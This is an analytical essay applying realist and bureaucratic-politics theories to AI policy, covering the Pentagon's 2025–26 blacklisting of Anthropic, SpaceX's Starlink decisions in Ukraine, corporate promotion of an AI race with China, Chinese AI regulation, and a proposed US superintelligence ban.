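In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder asks why great powers so often expand until other states combine against them. Snyder, a defensive realist, agrees that the international system punishes such behaviour. He thinks states expand anyway because the groups that profit from expansion or arms spending are small and well organised, while the costs fall on everyone. These groups can rarely get their way alone, so they support one another's projects, a practice called logrolling. They justify the combined programme by exaggerating foreign threats and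 the advantages of attacking first. In Germany before 1914, heavy industry and the navy got a battle fleet, which antagonised Britain, and landowners got tariffs on grain, which antagonised Russia.

Groups can gain by backing one another's projects even when the country as a whole loses. Suppose a country consists of ten groups that share all public costs equally. Three of them each want a project that brings that group 6 and costs the country 10, or 1 per group. If the three back one another and win, each gains 6 and pays 3, while the other seven lose 3 each. The country as a whole loses 12. If it took six groups to win, each with its own project, every member would pay 6 to gain 6 and would get nothing from the deal overall. This is roughly why Snyder expected democracies, which need broad coalitions, to behave better than states run by a few powerful cartels. He also warned that people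 who spread such myths may come to believe them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put the company's Claude models on its internal platform, GenAI.mil. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to build autonomous weapons. According to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026), the Pentagon asked the company to replace this clause with wording that allowed "all lawful uses". Pentagon officials thought that the law, not a supplier, should decide what the armed forces may do. Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. There are few first-hand accounts of the negotiations. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), which presents the Pentagon's version, notes that published reports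 contradict one another in places.

By late February 2026 the Pentagon had given Anthropic an ultimatum. According to *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), one of its threats involved the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put defence orders first. Instead, on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth wrote that soldiers would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The designation is hard to reconcile with the earlier threat, because forcing a company to sell implies that the armed forces need its product.

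Before the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the US government had never applied that label to an American company. Former officials, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, wrote in a letter that Congress meant it for companies "beholden to Beijing or Moscow", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

The way the ban was carried out looks a lot like Allison's organisational model. Hegseth had forbidden military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, but the department later limited the ban to their work on defence contracts. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traces how the deadline slipped from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September. The 2 April memo that set the last date repeated an earlier one almost word for word but no longer called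 the company an unacceptable risk. The Air Force took seven weeks to pass the order on in a memo of less than a page. Its research laboratory took another seven weeks to send a formal notice on 9 July, which told contractors to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. By then 98 of the 180 days allowed had passed, although some contractors had heard earlier.

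By July, Hegseth's single decision had become dozens of slightly different ones, as other offices sent out their own demands with different deadlines and wording. Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) describes one form on which a contractor could arguably tick either box.

On 27 August, five days before the laboratory's deadline, federal judge Rita Lin struck down the designation. The government had finally handed over the records meant to justify it, which the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls "slim". Lin ruled that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against a critic. She also noted that officials had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

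Lin's decision did not free contractors from the ban, because the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law. Anthropic had to challenge that designation in a different court, and Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) stresses that the two cases are separate. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, though one judge dissented, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). In October, 17 former officials from both parties asked the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge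 D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026). Unless the court reconsiders, contractors must keep Claude out of their Pentagon work but may use it for civilian customers.

The administration was divided as well. In early September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, insisted that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, one day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke about the company (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, concluded that the administration was "not entirely aligned". In another dispute, which lasted weeks, the government restricted two of Anthropic's most powerful models and then lifted the restrictions (CBS News, *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*).

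A realist can make a reasonable case for the ban, but it would justify declining to renew Anthropic's contract, not barring contractors from all dealings with the company. The realist would argue that an army should not depend on a supplier that might refuse in the middle of a war, and that it loses little by dropping one company when several sell comparable models. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by that month, so it expected to manage without the company. But this argument does not explain why a department that thought Claude dangerous gave itself seven months to remove it. Hegseth had also demanded the rapid adoption of commercial models in his own strategy, issued only weeks earlier.

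Allison's models explain the muddled execution well but not the decision, which the president and defence secretary made openly, so Krasner's objection applies here. The episode is better evidence that leaders had aims besides competing with China, including showing a company who was in charge, than that the bureaucracy defeated them.

### SpaceX and the war in Ukraine

SpaceX carries NASA's astronauts, launches many of the Pentagon's satellites and owns Starlink. In February 2026 it took over xAI, the developer of the Grok models, so one company now holds a large part of what realists would count as American power in space and AI. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has already had to make decisions about a war.

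Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, SpaceX switched on Starlink there at the public request of a Ukrainian minister. Later that year Ukraine asked the company to extend the service to the coast of Crimea, so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. Musk refused and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major escalation of the war. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) stated that Musk had cut off existing coverage during the attack, but Isaacson corrected this because SpaceX had never activated the service in that area. In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered staff to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive in 2022. SpaceX denied the report.

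In 2023 SpaceX said it had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. The same year the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Ukraine's service, which made it American policy rather than a favour from the company. In early 2026 SpaceX worked with Ukraine to block terminals that Russian forces had obtained.

The results were close to what Washington wanted, since the Biden administration also feared escalation in 2022 and limited how Ukraine could use what it was given. A realist could therefore say that the company's decisions made little difference to the outcome. But when Musk weighed the risk of a Russian nuclear response to an attack on Crimea, he was making a judgement that realists assign to governments, and no government could be sure how he would decide. The same uncertainty would matter in a war over Taiwan. Starlink would be very hard for China to destroy,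 but Musk also runs Tesla, which makes a large share of its cars in Shanghai, and China could use that to put pressure on him.

The American government has several ways to direct SpaceX. The company needs federal licences to launch rockets and use radio frequencies, and it earns billions of dollars from federal contracts. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president take control of communications stations in wartime. SpaceX also sells the armed forces and intelligence agencies a separate service, Starshield, which gives them more control than ordinary Starlink customers have.

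A public quarrel between Trump and Musk in June 2025 showed the limits of this power. Trump suggested ending SpaceX's contracts, and Musk replied that the company would retire its Dragon capsule, then the only American spacecraft flying crews to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours, and the large contracts continued. Two months earlier the Space Force had assigned SpaceX 28 of 54 planned military launches, and competitors could not have taken over those launches quickly.

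As in the chip trade between countries, a government's power over a company depends on what it could buy elsewhere. The Pentagon could ban Anthropic because other developers sold similar models, but it could not ban SpaceX without grounding many of its own satellites. It is trying to reduce this dependence by paying Blue Origin and United Launch Alliance for launches. Until they can fly as often as SpaceX, American space policy will depend partly on SpaceX's goodwill.

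### Who promotes the race with China

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, argues that American technology companies have spread the idea of an AI race with China and profited from it. The paper compares what companies and investors said about China in advertisements, testimony to Congress and advice to the government with what the same people were asking for. It also traces how money and staff moved between companies, foundations, think tanks and government, and compares the American view of Chinese policy with China's plans. One of the co-authors lays out much of the evidence in a Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

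In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators who were considering new rules for Facebook that regulation could leave the United States behind China. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 proposals for the government's AI plan mention China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules on training data. Scale AI's chief executive bought a full-page newspaper advertisement urging Trump to win "the AI War"; the company had received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

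AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the merging of economic and security goals "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri thinks the belief that countries must give up safety rules to stay ahead survives because it suits both companies and politicians. He points out that any lead gained from deregulation would not last. By one measure, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months.

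This fits Snyder's account well. The companies that profit are few and organised, the risks fall on everyone, and a single slogan unites groups with different aims. Generals want more autonomous weapons, developers want fewer rules and energy firms want new power plants, and all of them can say that China makes it urgent. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, told Transformer about an open secret among officials: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

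The method shows who promoted the idea and who benefited, but not how much the promotion affected policy. Officials had their own reasons to worry about China, including its military growth and its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and might have adopted similar policies without any company lobbying them. Collecting examples of companies invoking China also leaves out cases where they lobbied without mentioning China, or mentioned it and lost. A fuller study would start from a list of policy decisions, record what companies asked for in each, and check whether companies succeeded more often when they cited China.

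Appeals to competition with China did not always succeed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without the ban, but the Senate later removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

Companies also disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the danger from China to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Because both appeal to the race, the race narrative can't explain which of them prevailed at any given time. Their disagreement suggests that a company's view of the threat often matches its business, as Snyder would expect. But Anthropic's warnings about China did not make it more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms, so conviction probably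 plays a part too.

The critics have interests of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funded some of the research groups that, according to the article, shaped Biden's policy of containing China. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, co-wrote the paper. The article still names the foundation and describes its links to OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the account easier to trust.

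In an earlier paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and argued that the story of a race for dominance is largely untrue. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly argues that the race to AGI is mainly among American companies. If so, American AI would have advanced almost as fast without a Chinese rival, and the realist prediction that each state builds up in response to its rival would not apply to it. Competition among companies explains the timing of most new models better than anything Beijing has done. The prediction is more accurate for government measures such as export controls and military contracts.

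### Fear for the regime in China

In *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), the political scientist Jinghan Zeng finds that ChatGPT's appearance in November 2022 made China's leaders anxious about falling behind the United States and about the security of the regime. A foreign chatbot can answer questions about the Communist Party that Chinese censors would block. A Chinese chatbot might too, because its developers can't fully predict what it will write.

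Beijing had reason to let its companies develop chatbots as fast as they could, because it worried about the United States, but also to hold them back, because it worried about its own people. According to Zeng, it regulated generative AI to keep order at home while also promoting Chinese models. The success of DeepSeek's model then alarmed Washington and intensified the competition.

Realists can see a security dilemma in this sequence, but neither government ordered the product that frightened the other; OpenAI and DeepSeek released their models for their own reasons. Zeng's emphasis on the regime also complicates the realist assumption that states put survival first. The Communist Party's survival in power and China's survival as a state are different goals, and a chatbot that criticises the party threatens only the first. A realist who counts both as "survival" can explain why Beijing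 promoted AI and why it restrained it, but only by making the assumption loose enough to fit opposite policies.

China's rules on generative AI came out of bargaining. In April 2023 the country's internet regulator, whose main job is to control content, published a draft that required everything a model generated to be true and accurate. Seven agencies, including the industry and science ministries and the state economic planners, issued the final version in July. Companies now only had to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and models they did not offer to the public were exempt. Under Allison's bureaucratic model, we would expect this result once officials responsible for growth had joined the discussion.

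Local governments have their own goals. Many built AI data centres because Beijing had made AI a priority and officials earn promotion by pursuing Beijing's priorities. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese reports that up to 80 per cent of the new computing capacity stood idle. That July Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Provincial officials competing with one another built many of the hundreds of new data centres, but from abroad the construction might look like preparation for a race with other countries.

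Chinese companies want the Nvidia chips that Beijing has mostly kept out. Several of their leaders say they are pursuing AGI, but the government's AI Plus plan does not mention it. Transformer also finds no sign that Beijing has tried to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a national project to build AGI would probably require. Beijing has far more power over Chinese companies than Washington has over American ones. In 2020 it halted the stock-market debut of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. So far it has used that power over AI companies mainly to control the content their models produce and which chips they buy.

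An American official who treats all this as a single Chinese strategy is likely to see more purpose in it than there is, and a Chinese official who reads American companies' advertisements as government policy would make the same mistake. Interest groups that exaggerate a threat at home can also strengthen their counterparts abroad. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the United States published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

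### Opposition in Congress

Some American politicians want to stop the race. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency", according to Newsweek.

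Sanders and Casar in effect hold the beliefs in the bottom row of the previous section's disaster table, where holding back is best whatever the rival does. Trump's slogan about winning AI fits the top row. The table uses one estimate of the danger for each government, but in Washington the estimate that guides policy depends on who has the votes.

Taken alone, the bill is weak evidence of division, because members of Congress introduce thousands of bills that never become law. An American law would also not reach developers in China, so realists would expect Congress to reject it as long as Chinese companies could carry on. Sanders met a version of this argument when he discussed international cooperation on AI with two Chinese scientists at the Capitol. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat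 to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. Within weeks, though, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments might open official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

Congress has overruled an administration on a military technology before. In 1985 it stopped the F-15 anti-satellite tests while the Soviet Union was observing its own moratorium. China has made no comparable offer on superintelligence, which is probably a bigger obstacle to the bill than the companies' lobbying.

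### What realists can reply

Waltz's defenders can answer that none of these episodes contradicts his theory, because he wanted to explain the pressures on states and not each policy. By this standard, the Pentagon's continued adoption of AI throughout the Anthropic dispute matters more than which company supplied it. Musk's decisions in Ukraine likewise did not change which states were strongest or whom they feared. This defence is fair to what Waltz claimed, but it leaves his theory almost useless for predicting whether the United States will restrict chips, ban superintelligence or lose the use of a satellite network in a crisis.

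Another reply is that governments tolerate independent companies only while the stakes are low, and can take them over when security demands it. The United States government ran the country's railways during the First World War, and a president who believed that superintelligence was months away might well seize the leading laboratories. But such takeovers have had mixed success. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him give them back within two months. A government that took over an AI company would acquire its data centres and models but could not make its researchers stay. Anthropic did not give way when the government threatened to use the Defense Production Act, although the government never tested how far the law would reach.

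Neoclassical realists add domestic politics to realist theory. Gideon Rose, who named the approach in 1998, wrote that they start from a state's relative power, which sets the broad limits of its foreign policy, and then study how leaders and institutions turn that power into decisions. Fareed Zakaria's *From Wealth to Power* (1998) uses this approach to explain why the United States, which was among the world's richest countries by the 1870s, hardly expanded abroad until the 1890s. Zakaria argues that the federal government was at first too weak to use the nation's wealth, and that expansion followed once the government had grown stronger.

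Zakaria's distinction between what a nation has and what its government can use applies well to AI. American companies control most of the world's AI computing power, but a realist who counts it all as American power assumes that Washington could direct it. The disputes with Anthropic and Musk make that doubtful. China's much smaller share may be more useful to Beijing than a simple comparison suggests, because Beijing can more easily tell companies what to do with it.

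Jeffrey Legro and Andrew Moravcsik objected to this approach in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (1999). They thought that realists who add beliefs, institutions and interest groups to their explanations are borrowing from rival theories and keeping only the name. The theory may also become impossible to disprove, since realists can explain a state's response to a threat by outside pressure and the lack of a response by domestic politics.

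Adding domestic divisions to Waltz's theory is useful when it produces a different prediction that could prove wrong. Suppose Waltz's theory implies a 90 per cent chance that a state will respond to a rival's build-up, while a neoclassical version implies only 50 per cent for a government as divided as the American one. A response would then favour Waltz's theory by 9 to 5, and no response would favour the neoclassical version by 5 to 1, so either theory could lose support. But if analysts judge how divided the government was only after seeing what it did, the neoclassical version makes no prediction in advance and no result could count against it.

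Randall Schweller's *Unanswered Threats* (2006) comes closer to a version of realism that evidence could prove wrong. He argues that states respond too weakly to threats when their elites disagree, when leaders struggle among themselves, when society is fragmented or when the government fears being overthrown. An analyst can look for most of these conditions before knowing what the state will do. If he is right, the American dispute over superintelligence should make the country's response to China weaker and more erratic than one would expect from its wealth. Zeng's findings imply that fear for the regime could also hold China back.

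So far neoclassical realists have mostly explained AI policy after the event, and their account of the disputes involving Anthropic and SpaceX adds little to a good history of them. Their claim that international pressure comes first can be tested, however, because it implies that divisions at home should narrow when a threat becomes unmistakable. If a Chinese company released a model clearly better than any American one, neoclassical realists would expect the Pentagon to settle with Anthropic and support in Congress for a ban on superintelligence to fall. If the Pentagon and Congress carried on as before, domestic politics would explain most of their behavior, and there would be little reason to call the explanation realist.
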